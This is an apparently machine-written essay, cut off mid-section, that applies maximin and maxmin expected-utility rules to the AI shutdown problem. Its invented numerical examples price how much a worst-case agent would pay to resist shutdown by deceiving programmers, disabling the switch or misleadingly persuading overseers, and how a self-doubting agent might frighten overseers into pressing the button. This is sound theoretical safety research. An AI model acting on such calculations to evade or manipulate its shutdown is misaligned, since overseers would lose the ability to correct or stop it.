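# Maximin and ambiguity-averse AI agents facing uncertainty about being shut down

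## The shutdown button, ambiguity and worst-case decision rules

Maximin is a rule for choosing under uncertainty that picks the option whose worst possible outcome is best. The mathematician Abraham Wald brought the rule into statistics, and economists later developed less extreme versions for agents who know something about how likely the outcomes are but not enough to assign each outcome a single probability. Decision theorists call that kind of uncertainty ambiguity, and they call an agent that avoids it ambiguity-averse.

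The shutdown problem, which comes from the separate literature on AI safety, is how to build a capable artificial agent that lets people switch it off. Few people have written about what an agent that plans for the worst does when it cannot tell how likely someone is to switch it off. Most of the theory needed to answer this question already exists, but it was developed for other purposes, so answering it requires applying established theorems to small examples. Any example that gives the agent a range of probabilities for its own shutdown illustrates those theorems and is not a published result.

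### The shutdown problem

Some AI systems, such as DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, are easy to switch off because they have no information about their off-switch and cannot interfere with it. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) contrasts MuZero with an agent that has a goal, knows people could shut it down, and can disable the switch. Whether that agent shuts down depends partly on what it wants, or, as Thornley allows, on what it acts as if it wants. Many goals give it a reason to resist, because an agent usually achieves more of its goal by staying on.

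Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) first stated the problem in *Corrigibility*. Their agent maximises expected utility and has a button that stops it. They want it to shut down when someone presses the button, to have no incentive to prevent or cause a press, to build only successors that also obey the button, and otherwise to pursue the ordinary goal its programmers gave it. Thornley's shorter version says that the agent should shut down when the button is pressed, should neither prevent nor cause the press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. The last condition matters because an agent could meet the others and still be useless. Soares and colleagues chose the button as a small case of the larger problem of keeping a system open to correction, and did not expect anyone to put literal buttons on advanced systems.

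Whether an agent has an incentive to interfere with its shutdown button depends on how much it values being shut down. Suppose that running is worth 10 to the agent and that the button stays unpressed with probability 0.8 if the agent does nothing special. Deceiving its programmers would raise that probability to 0.9 but reduce the value of running to 9. If shutdown is worth 0, doing nothing has an expected utility of 8 and deception has 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the agent deceives. If shutdown is worth 2, the figures are 8.4 and 8.3, so it does not. Soares and colleagues prove that for any such manoeuvre that makes running less valuable, there is a value of shutdown below which the agent prefers the manoeuvre. They also prove that if the value of shutdown is too high, the agent gains by getting its own button pressed, perhaps by alarming the programmers. In their simplest model, these incentives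 vanish when shutdown is worth exactly as much as the agent could get by running, although Thornley reports that agents built on this kind of indifference fail to be safely switchable in other ways.

Thornley recasts the agent's choice as one among three actions. Leave means not touching the button, and the probability of a press is then g. Prevent means trying to stop a press, which lowers the probability to f. Cause means trying to bring a press about, which raises the probability to h. So 0 ≤ f < g < h ≤ 1. In the basic set-up, either someone presses the button and the agent shuts down at once, or nobody does and it carries on. The three actions change only the probabilities of these two outcomes. Thornley uses this set-up for the first of three theorems, which links an agent's preference about the press to which of the three actions it chooses.

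Both papers give the agent precise beliefs. In *Corrigibility*, each first action comes with one probability distribution over what the agent will then observe, including whether the button is pressed. Thornley's f, g and h are also single numbers, and they represent the agent's own beliefs rather than frequencies in the world. The result in the deception example depended on the 0.8 and the 0.9, so an agent that could not supply those two numbers could not do the calculation.

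### Risk and ambiguity

A bet on a fair coin involves risk, because the outcome is uncertain but the probability is known. Ambiguity means that the probability itself is uncertain. The decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg devised the standard demonstration that people treat the two differently. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) describes his urn, which holds 90 balls. Exactly 30 are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an undisclosed proportion. One ball is drawn, and four bets are available.

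| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On red | $100 | $0 | $0 | exactly 1/3 |
| On black | $0 | $100 | $0 | 0 to 2/3 |
| On red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 | 1/3 to 1 |
| On black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 | exactly 2/3 |

Most people prefer the bet on red to the bet on black, and the bet on black or yellow to the bet on red or yellow. No single probability distribution fits both preferences. The first requires red to be more probable than black. The second requires black or yellow to be more probable than red or yellow, which means black must be more probable than red, since yellow is in both bets. Risk aversion doesn't explain the choices either, because there are only two prizes and anyone who maximises expected utility wants the better chance of the $100.

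*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) argues that these choices are deliberate and orderly rather than mistaken, and that a definite rule can describe them even though no probabilities lie behind them. The economist Frank Knight is often credited with separating risk from uncertainty, but Machina and Siniscalchi point out that his distinction concerned whether objective probabilities exist. Knight, writing before Ellsberg, believed instead that people without objective probabilities still form an estimate and act on it as they would on any other probability.

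An agent with a shutdown button plausibly faces something closer to the bet on black than to the bet on red. Whether someone presses the button depends on what certain people decide, and the agent may not know who they are. Thornley assumes for simplicity that all humans want the same things, and concedes that this is false. Without that assumption, the chance of a press varies with whoever is on duty. The overseers also work under policies that the agent may never have seen. One firm might switch a system off at the first strange log entry, and another only after a committee has met. An agent could also be nearly certain that someone will retire it eventually, but have no idea whether that will happen at the next step or the ten-thousandth. If it has been running without a break, it can learn little about this from its own history, because it has never been shut down for good.

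A Bayesian, who holds that a rational agent always has a single probability for any event, would reply that the agent should list the kinds of overseer it might have, weight them by how likely they are, and take the average. If strict overseers press the button with probability 0.4, lenient ones press it with probability 0.1, and the two kinds are equally likely, then g is 0.25. This works if the agent has grounds for the weights, but often it will have no more grounds for them than for g itself. Whether it should make up a number anyway is an old dispute. For a designed agent, we can also ask how we want it to behave and how to make it behave that way. Thornley calls the study of these questions "constructive decision theory". A designer might give an agent ambiguity aversion, or find that training has produced it, so on this view it makes sense to ask how ambiguity aversion affects the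 agent's behaviour around a shutdown button before settling whether the aversion is rational.

### Maximin and maxmin expected utility

Worst-case rules start from a list of states of nature, which are the ways the world could be, for all the agent knows. An act gives an outcome in each state. As Thornley warns, the shutdown model uses "state" differently, to mean the condition of the environment at a moment. One way to connect the two uses is to let each state of nature specify whether the button would be pressed under each action. With only Leave and Prevent available, there are four states of nature: the button is pressed either way; it is pressed only if the agent leaves it alone, so prevention works; it is pressed only if the agent interferes, so prevention backfires; or it stays unpressed either way. A probability distribution over these four states determines both g and f, and f is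 below g exactly when "works" is more probable than "backfires". An agent unsure of the distribution is therefore unsure of both g and f, and the two may vary together.

Write A for an act, A(s) for its outcome in state s, and u for the agent's utility function. Wald's maximin gives each act the value

W(A) = the minimum, over all states s, of u(A(s))

and picks the act with the highest value. No probabilities enter. *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* traces the rule to John von Neumann's theory of games: Wald put Nature in the opponent's chair and had the decision maker prepare for an adversary.

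Maximin's choice between two acts can change when the same bonus is added to both in only one state. Let act A yield 2 in one state and 6 in another, and let act B yield 3 in both. Maximin picks B, because its worst outcome is 3 and A's is 2. Now add a bonus of 5 to whatever the agent gets in the first state. A yields 7 and 6, B yields 8 and 3, and maximin switches to A. An expected-utility maximiser would not switch, because the bonus raises the expected utility of both acts by the same amount. Maximin therefore lacks the property that TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) call bonus invariance. Had the bonus been paid in every state, maximin would still have picked B, since both minima would have risen equally. An early comparison of such rules, Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951), gave axioms for maximin and several competing criteria.

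Maximin ignores everything the agent knows about likelihood, which is a lot to throw away. In the urn, it would treat the bet on red as worthless because the ball might not be red. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, keep the worst-case idea and move it from outcomes to probabilities. The agent has a set C of probability distributions that it treats as possible, its set of priors. Each act gets the value

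V(A) = the minimum, over all distributions p in C, of Σ p(s) · u(A(s))

where the sum runs over the states. In words, work out the act's expected utility under every distribution in the set and keep the lowest. If C contains one distribution, this is ordinary expected utility. If C contains every distribution over a finite list of states, one of them puts all its weight on the worst state, and the rule gives back Wald's maximin.

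In the urn example, suppose $100 is worth 1, $0 is worth 0, and C contains every distribution that gives red a probability of exactly 1/3. The bet on red is then worth 1/3, and the bet on black is worth 0 because C includes the case with no black balls. The bet on red or yellow is worth 1/3 because C includes the case with no yellow balls, and the bet on black or yellow is worth 2/3. These values reproduce the usual choices. C need not be so extreme, as Machina and Siniscalchi note. It is enough for red's probability to stay at 1/3 while black's ranges from below 1/3 to above it.

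The agent's least favourable distribution depends on which act it is evaluating. It values the bet on black as if the urn had no black balls, and the bet on red or yellow as if 60 of the balls were black. This is why the rule can fit choices that no single distribution fits.

### What the axioms require

Gilboa and Schmeidler showed which patterns of preference these formulas correspond to. In their framework, acts yield lotteries with known odds, so an agent's prize can depend both on the state of nature and on something like a roulette wheel. Acts can therefore be mixed. A half-and-half mixture of A and B gives, in every state, an even chance of the lottery A yields there or the one B yields. An act is constant if it gives the same lottery in every state, so it can involve risk but not ambiguity.

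Expected utility theory shares four of the six axioms. First, the agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences are transitive. Second, its preferences are continuous, so no act is so good or so bad that a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else. Third, if one act gives at least as good a lottery as another in every state, the agent likes that act at least as much as the other. Fourth, the agent strictly prefers at least one act to another.

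The main change is to the independence axiom. In its standard form, the axiom requires an agent that prefers A to B to also prefer a mixture of A with any third act Z to the same mixture of B with Z. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when Z is constant, and call the weaker condition certainty independence. They object that the standard axiom ignores hedging. A third act with good outcomes in the states where A has bad ones can offset A's exposure to ambiguity but not B's, and a constant act cannot do this. Maximin treats the bonus as it does for the same reason. A bonus in one state can raise one act's worst case without raising another's, whereas a bonus in every state raises them all equally.

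Certainty independence permits the agent to like or dislike hedging. The sixth axiom, uncertainty aversion, rules out disliking it. If the agent is indifferent between A and B, it must like any mixture of them at least as much as either. In the urn example, under the set C above, a bet on black and a bet on yellow are each worth 0. A half-and-half mixture of the two gives an even chance of $100 whether the ball is black or yellow, so the unknown proportion no longer matters and the agent wins with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. Full independence would forbid the agent from preferring the mixture, since it makes a mixture of two equally good acts exactly as good as each of them.

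Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem says that an agent satisfies five of the six axioms, including uncertainty aversion, if and only if its choices fit the maxmin formula for some utility function and some closed, convex set of priors. (Convex means that the set also contains every average of its members.) The remaining axiom, which rules out universal indifference, makes the set unique. The proof shows what each new axiom contributes. Certainty independence ensures that adding a constant to an act's utility in every state adds the same constant to its value. Uncertainty aversion ensures that the value of a sum is at least the sum of the values. Any monotone way of valuing acts that has these properties and scales with the stakes is equivalent to taking the minimum expected utility over a set of probability distributions. The version that Gilboa and Schmeidler published in 1989 has the same axioms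 and theorem. *Recursive multiple-priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2003) later imposed versions of all six axioms at every point in time, for agents that learn as they go.

### What a set of priors expresses

The theorem recovers the set of priors from choices, so it does not explain where the set comes from. Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that it may be an extension of personal belief for someone with too little information to form a single prior. Or it may be the set of distributions that a statistical problem leaves open, in which case the theorem supports Wald's rule for choosing when no prior distribution is available. In Ellsberg's rule, as Machina and Siniscalchi present it, the agent forms a best estimate, gives it a weight that reflects confidence, and gives the remaining weight to the worst of the other distributions that still seem reasonable. This is maxmin expected utility with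 a set of priors that shrinks as confidence grows.

So a wide set of probabilities can mean that the agent knows little or that it is very cautious, and its choices may not reveal which. Machina and Siniscalchi cite an example with the urn. One agent's set includes every probability of black from 0 to 2/3, and the agent gives a weight of 2/3 to the worst expected utility and 1/3 to the best. A second agent considers only the worst expected utility, but its set includes only probabilities of black from 2/9 to 4/9. (The chapter states only the lower limit; the upper one comes from treating yellow the same way.) The two agents make identical choices between bets on the urn, though the first seems to know less and the second seems more cautious.

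Ceron and Vergopoulos (2020), in *Recursive objective and subjective multiple priors*, respond by keeping one set of the distributions that hard evidence leaves open and another of those the agent uses to choose. Their axioms of consistency and caution connect the two sets, and the second can include distributions that the first does not.

The difference would matter to whoever manages the agent at the button. Suppose one agent's best estimate of the probability of a press under Leave is 0.2, and it gives that estimate a weight of 0.75 and allows any probability for the remaining 0.25. Ellsberg's formula then gives it a range of press probabilities from 0.15 to 0.40. A second agent has records that show only that overseers press between 15 and 40 per cent of the time. If running is worth 10 and shutdown is worth 0, both agents use the worst case, a 0.40 chance of a press, and value Leave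 at 0.6 × 10 = 6. An agent sure of the 0.2 would value it at 8. The two agents will behave the same way at the button, but better records would narrow the second agent's range, while the first might need only more trust in the estimate it already has.

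## How much a worst-case agent would pay to avoid shutdown

Suppose an agent knows that running is worth 10 to it and shutdown is worth 0, but has no single probability that someone will press the shutdown button. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin expected utility, it would give up a moderate amount to prevent a press, sometimes less than an agent with no aversion to ambiguity would. Under Wald's maximin, it would give up either nothing or nearly everything it has. Nobody appears to have published this calculation for shutdown, so the formulas and amounts here are new, and come from applying established decision rules to invented numbers.

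### The price of a lower chance of a press

If the press probability after some action is p, the agent gets 10 with probability 1 − p and 0 otherwise, so the action's expected utility is 10 × (1 − p). This falls as p rises. When the agent has a range of values for p, the lowest expected utility therefore comes from the top of the range:

V(action) = 10 × (1 − the highest press probability after that action)

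The rest of the range makes no difference, so if the agent learned that its overseers might be far more lenient than it had supposed, but the strictest possibility stayed the same, it would value the action exactly as before.

The price of prevention is the most utility the agent would give up, whether or not someone then presses the button, to take Prevent rather than Leave. A cost of c that falls in every state lowers the expected utility under every prior by c, so it lowers the minimum by c too. Prevent is worth its cost as long as its value minus c is at least the value of Leave, which gives

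price of prevention = 10 × (highest press probability under Leave − highest press probability under Prevent)

For other utilities, the 10 becomes the difference between the value of running and the value of shutdown.

In the main example, the press probability ranges from 0.1 to 0.4 under Leave and is exactly 0.05 under Prevent. The agent might not know who is on duty, for instance, but know that a certain way of disabling the switch fails one time in twenty. In the worst case, Leave is worth 10 × 0.6 = 6 and Prevent is worth 10 × 0.95 = 9.5, so the agent would pay up to 3.5 for Prevent. An expected-utility agent that used the midpoint of the range, 0.25, would value Leave at 7.5 and pay up to 2.0, so ambiguity aversion accounts for the other 1.5.

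The worst-case agent would accept a slightly higher cost if it bears the cost only when it keeps running, as in the example of an agent that deceives its programmers. Prevent is then worth 0.95 × (10 − c), so the agent would accept a cost of up to about 3.68, compared with 2.11 for the midpoint agent.

We can also measure how much an agent would give up to avoid shutdown by the work it would leave undone. Thornley's third theorem concerns agents that sacrifice some of their goal at an early step to influence the button at a later one. In Thornley's example, an agent that discovers facts would forgo 50 at the first step to avoid shutdown at the second, where it can discover 101. This example compares certain shutdown with certain survival. With the press probabilities of the main example instead, and each fact worth 1, the maxmin agent would forgo at most 101 × 0.35, or about 35 facts, and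 the midpoint agent about 20, so neither would give up 50. A less patient agent, which counts later facts for less, would give up proportionately fewer, in line with Thornley's finding that more patient agents will sacrifice more.

Overseers could lower the maxmin agent's price without pressing the button less often on average. Convincing the agent that the probability of a press under Leave was exactly 0.25 would lower its price from 3.5 to 2.0. Convincing it that the probability might be as low as zero would not change the price if 0.4 remained possible.

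### When the ambiguity lies in prevention

Now reverse the ambiguity. The overseers follow a documented policy, so the press probability under Leave is exactly 0.25. The agent has never tried to interfere with its button, and an attempt might succeed completely or raise an alarm, so the probability under Prevent is anywhere from 0 to 0.4. (Thornley's definition of Prevent requires it to lower the agent's press probability. Some of the priors here violate that condition, so Prevent now means an attempt that may backfire.)

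The midpoint agent puts the probability under Prevent at 0.2 and values Prevent at 8 and Leave at 7.5, so it interferes. The maxmin agent values Prevent at 6 and Leave at 7.5, so it leaves the button alone. Its price of prevention is −1.5, meaning someone would have to pay it 1.5 to interfere.

One formula covers both examples. The top of a range is its midpoint plus half its width, so

price = 10 × (midpoint under Leave − midpoint under Prevent) + 10 × (half-width under Leave − half-width under Prevent)

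The worst-case agent's price is the midpoint agent's price plus a term for ambiguity aversion, which depends on the widths of the two ranges. The sum is 2.0 + 1.5 = 3.5 in the main example and 0.5 − 2.0 = −1.5 in the reversed example. If the ranges are equally wide, ambiguity aversion doesn't affect the price, however wide they are.

There is a close parallel in health economics. Berger, Bleichrodt and Eeckhoudt found that ambiguity aversion makes a decision maker more inclined to treat a patient when the diagnosis is ambiguous (*Treatment decisions under ambiguity*, 2013). A supplementary note, *Diagnostic and Therapeutic ambiguity under maxmin expected utility*, shows that their results also hold under Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin rule. When the diagnosis is ambiguous, a maxmin decision maker acts on the highest probability of illness it considers possible, and so leans strongly towards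 treatment. But when the patient is certainly ill and the treatment's failure rate is ambiguous, ambiguity aversion makes doing nothing more attractive.

The reversed shutdown example has the same structure as the uncertain treatment case. The diagnostic case differs slightly from the main example, because treatment changes how bad the illness is but not how likely it is. A version of the shutdown example can match this. Suppose the probability that someone tries to press the button is 0.1 to 0.4 whatever the agent does, and tampering blocks seven in eight attempts. The chance of a successful press under Prevent is then 0.0125 to 0.05. The price is again 3.5, because the highest probabilities of a successful press are still 0.4 without tampering and 0.05 with it.

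Which pattern an actual agent would face depends on how it can interfere. Thornley's list of possible methods includes disabling the off-switch and dissuading people with misleading arguments. Disabling the switch has the same effect whoever is on duty, but the effect of an argument depends on the listener. Suppose that disabling the switch leaves a press probability of exactly 0.05, while persuasion leaves it somewhere between 0 and 0.08. The midpoint agent prefers persuasion, which it values at 9.6, to disabling the switch, which it values at 9.5. The maxmin agent prefers to disable the switch, because it also values that at 9.5 but values persuasion at only 9.2. So ambiguity aversion may change how an agent interferes as well as whether it does, and a designer who saw less manipulation of people could not infer that the button was safe.

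### Maximin pays nothing or almost everything

Wald's maximin ignores probabilities, so any action that could end in shutdown is worth 0 to the agent, however unlikely shutdown is. In the main example, both Leave and Prevent could end in shutdown, so both are worth 0. Any cost that the agent pays in every state would make Prevent's worst outcome negative, so a maximin agent pays nothing to cut the risk of shutdown from 0.4 to 0.05, or even from 0.99 to 0.01.

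If an action makes shutdown impossible but reduces the agent's payoff by c, its worst outcome is 10 − c, which is better than the 0 from being shut down as long as c is below 10. The agent will therefore give up almost the whole value of running to remove even a one-in-a-million risk of shutdown, while an expected-utility agent would give up at most 0.00001.

| Press probability under Leave | Press probability under Prevent | Price for the midpoint agent | Price under maxmin | Price under maximin |
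|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.05 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | 0 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 10 |
| one in a million | 0 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 10 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.05 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 0 |

(A maximin price of 10 means any amount short of 10.)

An agent in the real world can hardly ever make its own shutdown impossible, since a fire in the data centre would also shut it down. Maximin therefore usually gives the agent no reason to tamper with its shutdown button, but it also ranks all the agent's other actions equally. Suppose that working is worth 10 and idling is worth 3 if the agent keeps running, but that either might end in shutdown, which is worth 0. Both actions have a worst outcome of 0, so maximin gives the agent no reason to work. It also gives the agent no reason to prefer Leave to Cause, so the agent may press its own button.

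The obvious repair is to break ties by expected utility. An agent with a press probability of 0.25 would then work, since the expected utility of working is 7.5 rather than 2.25. It would also take Prevent in the main example if Prevent were free. If prevention had a cost that remained after shutdown, Leave would have the better worst outcome and the tie-breaker would not apply. If the cost fell only while the agent was running, the worst outcomes would still tie at 0, and the agent would pay up to about 2.11, the same as the midpoint agent. Its willingness to interfere would therefore depend on whether the cost remained after shutdown, which has little to do with safety. The repair also requires a single press probability, which the agent was supposed to lack, although maxmin expected utility could break the ties instead.

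Some paralysis remains even when ties are broken this way. Suppose the agent could raise the value of running from 10 to 1,000 by giving up 0.01 in every state. If shutdown remained possible, the agent would refuse, because its worst outcome would fall from 0 to −0.01.

Another way to break ties is to compare the second-worst outcomes, then the third-worst, and so on. The philosopher John Rawls used a similar rule to compare societies, starting with their worst-off members. In the shutdown-button case, Leave and Prevent still tie because each leads to shutdown in two of the four states. If the agent rules out the state in which prevention backfires, Prevent leads to shutdown in one of the remaining three states and Leave in two, so the agent chooses Prevent if it is free. The rule counts states without considering how likely they are, so the choice depends on how the agent happens to divide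 up the possibilities.

### Harsanyi's criticism and the replies to it

The best-known attack on maximin is Harsanyi's reply to Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls proposed that people would use maximin to choose institutions if they did not know what place they would occupy in society. The economist Harsanyi objected in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975) with the example of a New Yorker who can take a tedious, badly paid job at home or an excellent one in Chicago. To take the Chicago job, he has to fly there, and the plane might crash. Death is worse than a poor job, so by maximin he should stay in New York, however unlikely the crash and however good the Chicago job. Harsanyi adds that, by the same reasoning, nobody could ever cross a street or drive over a bridge.

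Harsanyi traces the fault to a failure of continuity. He argues that it is irrational for behaviour to depend wholly on an unfavourable event, however unlikely one thinks it is. For example, the maximin agent would pay almost 10 to remove a one-in-a-million risk. Harsanyi also denies that maximin lets anyone avoid probabilities, because a person who follows it acts as if the worst possibility had a probability of one, or nearly one. The shutdown prices support this, since the price formula yields maximin's two prices of 0 and 10 when the press probability is set to 1 for every action that might end in shutdown and 0 for every action that cannot.

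The continuity objection has much less force against maxmin expected utility with a moderate set of priors. Lowering the highest press probability under Leave by one percentage point lowers the price by 0.1, and the price doesn't jump when a probability reaches zero. The maxmin rule can also recommend the flight. Suppose the Chicago job is worth 10, the New York job 2 and death −1,000. A maxmin agent takes the Chicago job unless it considers a crash probability above about 0.8 per cent possible, and nobody with access to accident records should consider that possible. Harsanyi wrote before Gilboa and Schmeidler published their rule, but he thought all of maximin's relatives also led to highly irrational decisions in important cases.

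Harsanyi has another argument that would also apply to maxmin. Someone is offered a choice between $100 if a certain candidate wins an election and $100 if the candidate loses. Whichever bet they choose, they reveal a probability of at least one half for that outcome, so Harsanyi thinks they cannot help using subjective probabilities. This is true of a single choice. But a maxmin agent whose press probability ranges from 0.1 to 0.4 values a prize worth 1 at 0.1 if the prize depends on a press and at 0.6 if it depends on no press. With any single probability, the two values would add up to 1. Harsanyi would answer that such an agent breaks a compelling axiom of rationality, but that returns to the dispute over the independence axiom, which his election example does not settle.

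Defenders of worst-case rules usually reply that the rules apply only in some cases. Wald, whom Gilboa and Schmeidler quote, meant his rule for cases with no known prior distribution. The flight is not such a case, since airlines have long accident records. Rawls likewise objected, as Harsanyi reports, to probabilities with no basis in evidence. Harsanyi's own theory of justice, in which people judge a society as if they had an equal chance of being anyone in it, relies on such a probability. Philosophers still argue about that assumption. In *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, Weithman calls Lara Buchak's version of it untenable. The midpoint agent makes a similar assumption when it replaces a range of 0.1 to 0.4 with 0.25.

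Rawls also answered that "Maximin is a macro not a micro principle", meant for choosing a society's basic institutions and not for a doctor choosing between patients. Harsanyi thought this inept, because the same reasoning applies if his examples are enlarged to hundreds of thousands of patients. He seems right, and Rawls's reply would not help with a shutdown button either, since an agent might face that choice every day.

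The reply about evidence is better, but it supports maxmin more than maximin, because an agent usually knows a little about its overseers and maximin can't use that knowledge. Harsanyi concedes that maximin can give reasonable advice when it roughly agrees with expected utility, but claims that expected utility is always more sensible when the two disagree. In the main example, maxmin and the midpoint agent choose differently only if prevention costs between 2.0 and 3.5. At a cost of 3, the maxmin agent gains 0.5 by preventing shutdown if the true probability under Leave is 0.4 and loses 2.5 if it is 0.1. Whether preventing shutdown at that cost is foolish depends on how good the grounds are for the midpoint agent's estimate of 0.25, which Harsanyi's examples don't address.

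### How extreme the aversion can be

In the main example, the maxmin agent behaves exactly like an expected-utility agent that holds the most pessimistic prior in the maxmin agent's set, with a press probability of 0.4 under Leave and 0.05 under Prevent. Such an agent is extreme only if 0.4 is an extreme estimate.

A similar limit holds for any set of priors. A maxmin agent will pay no more for prevention than an expected-utility agent whose prior is the one in the set that makes a press under Leave most probable. The two agents value Leave equally, but the expected-utility agent values Prevent at least as highly, because the maxmin agent values Prevent by the worst prior for that option, which may be a different one. If the set contains only moderate priors, the maxmin agent will therefore pay only a moderate amount.

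The set may not be moderate. For an agent that follows Ellsberg's rule, with a best estimate of 0.2 under Leave and a weight of w on that estimate, the highest press probability is 1 − 0.8w. With Prevent still at exactly 0.05, the price is 9.5 − 8w. An agent with full confidence in its estimate pays 1.5, one with a weight of 0.75 pays 3.5, and one with no confidence pays 9.5, which is nearly the whole value of running. Less pessimistic rules for ambiguity would lower these prices, but repetition could raise them, since an agent that allows a press probability of 0.4 at each of five steps has a worst-case chance of only about 8 per cent of surviving all five.

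The price can also be large simply because the agent values running much more than shutdown. If running were worth a million more, the maxmin agent in the main example would pay up to 350,000 to prevent a press, and the midpoint agent would pay up to 200,000. Ambiguity aversion multiplies the price by 1.75 in this example whatever the stakes, so removing it would still leave an agent willing to pay up to 200,000. A designer worried about a price that large would do better to narrow the gap between the value of running and the value of shutdown, at least while the agent is sure that running is better.

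## When the worst case is to keep running

An agent that plans for the worst resists shutdown only if it is confident that running is better. If it doubts its own objective, the worst case may be that it keeps running, and the same caution then gives it a reason to seek shutdown.

Suppose an agent cares about what its designers really want, and the objective they programmed into it is their best attempt to describe this. The description is either sound or flawed. Running is worth 10 if the objective is sound and −20 if it is flawed, since a capable agent with the wrong objective can do a lot of damage. Shutdown is worth 0 in both cases. The agent has no single probability for a flaw, only a range from 0.1 to 0.5. (Nobody appears to have published this example, and the numbers are only illustrative.) The expected utility of running is

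10 − 30 × the probability of a flaw

An expected-utility agent that uses the midpoint, 0.3, values running at 1 and so prefers running to shutdown, whereas the maxmin agent uses 0.5, values running at −5, and so prefers shutdown.

Suppose the probability that the button is pressed is exactly 0.05 under Prevent, 0.25 under Leave and 0.95 under Cause, whether or not the objective is flawed.

| Action | Press probability | Value for the midpoint agent | Value under maxmin |
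|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 0.05 | 0.95 | −4.75 |
| Leave | 0.25 | 0.75 | −3.75 |
| Cause | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.25 |

The midpoint agent prevents the press but would give up only 0.2 to do so. The maxmin agent causes the press and would give up as much as 3.5 to do so.

Ambiguity about the press also has the opposite effect from before. If the press probability under Leave ranges from 0.1 to 0.4, and any value in that range can combine with any probability of a flaw, the maxmin agent uses 0.1, whereas it used 0.4 when running was certainly worth 10. Its worst case is now a flawed objective and overseers who rarely intervene, so it values Leave at 0.9 × −5 = −4.5.

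No amount of ambiguity aversion makes the agent reliably neutral about shutdown. If the best estimate of a flaw stays at 0.3 while the range around it widens, the maxmin agent prefers running when the top of the range is below one third, is indifferent at exactly one third, and prefers shutdown above that. A designer who hoped to cancel the agent's resistance by making it more cautious would have to set the top of the range at exactly one third, and any new evidence about the objective would shift it.

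Wald's maximin is again more extreme. Any action that might leave a flawed agent running has a worst outcome of −20, so an agent following maximin would give up almost 20 to make its shutdown certain, even if the chance of a flaw were one in a million.

### Why seeking shutdown is also a failure

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) lists a preference for shutdown among the proposed ways to keep an agent under control. The idea is that such an agent would do little damage, because it would switch itself off as soon as it could do any.

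This depends on how the agent can get itself switched off. If it has its own off-switch, it can use that without causing any other effects. If only the overseers can press the button, the agent has to persuade them, and the quickest way may be to frighten them. Its utility function assigns 0 to being shut down, however much harm the agent did to bring that about, unless the function includes that harm. This is why the shutdown problem rules out causing a press as well as preventing one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) restates Thornley's result that an agent that prefers a press will try to cause one.

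An agent that switches itself off whenever it can is also useless. Suppose the designers look at the evidence, agree that the chance of a flaw is about 0.3, and think the risk is worth taking. They switch the agent on and it switches itself off. They would probably then make it less cautious until it stayed on, and it would then prefer not to be switched off.

### Worst cases over several utility functions

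AI safety researchers have also considered applying the worst-case rule, often called minimax, directly to utility functions. The designers list several utility functions, any of which might be right, without saying how likely each is. The agent calculates each plan's expected utility under every function and picks the plan whose lowest expected utility is highest.

The proposal also has every function assign a score of 0 to the expected status quo, meaning what would happen if the agent shut down at the start. Since shutting down scores 0, the agent does something else only if its expected score is not below 0 on any function on the list. The claimed benefit is that the agent has a low impact, and that this impact is not bad in expectation under any utility function the designers thought of.

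Suppose there are two functions. Project A scores 4 on one and 1 on the other, so its lowest score is 1 and the agent goes ahead. Project B scores 10 and −1, so the agent would rather shut down. If the list includes a function and its exact opposite, any gain on one is a loss on the other, and the agent can do no better than shut down.

The benefit depends on where the zero point is set. Adding 5 to every score of the second function doesn't change how that function ranks outcomes. But shutdown now scores 0 and 5, and project B scores 10 and 4. The agent chooses B because its lowest score is 4 and shutdown's is 0, even though the second function still ranks B below shutdown. Setting the zero point also requires a forecast of how the world would go without the agent, including whether people would later build a better one. The promise concerns expected scores given what the agent knows, so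 a plan that passes the agent's test may look bad to designers who know more.

The scale of the functions also matters, but less. If project C scores 2 and 3, the agent prefers it to A, because C's lowest score is 2 and A's is 1. If we multiply the second function by 10, A's lowest score becomes 4 while C's stays at 2, so the agent prefers A. Both projects pass the test on either scale, but the choice between them depends on meaningless units.

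Setting the status quo at 0 doesn't solve the shutdown problem either. Project A is better than shutdown by every function on the list, so an agent halfway through it has a reason to stop anyone from pressing the button. That reason is stronger if stopping halfway would leave the second function at −3, because finishing would repair the loss. The proposal acknowledges a similar difficulty in a version that adds a small weight on one favoured utility function. An agent that learns the favoured function was wrong may start repairing the damage it has done to the others instead of shutting down at once.

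The rule does let an agent learn which utility function is right without first assigning each candidate a probability. Suppose there are two candidates. One option is worth 5 if the first is right and 0 if the second is, another option is the reverse, and a compromise is worth 3 either way. Without more information, the agent takes the compromise. If the agent first receives a signal that points to the right function with probability 0.75, following the signal has an expected value of 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 whichever function is right, so the agent follows it. A human's decision to press a shutdown button could be such a signal.

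### The off-switch game

In the examples so far, the agent learned nothing from a press about whether it ought to be running. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a case where it does. A robot wants to maximise a human's utility but does not know how much utility its proposed action would bring. It can act at once, bypassing the human, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also Defer, which means proposing the action and letting the human either approve it or switch the robot off.

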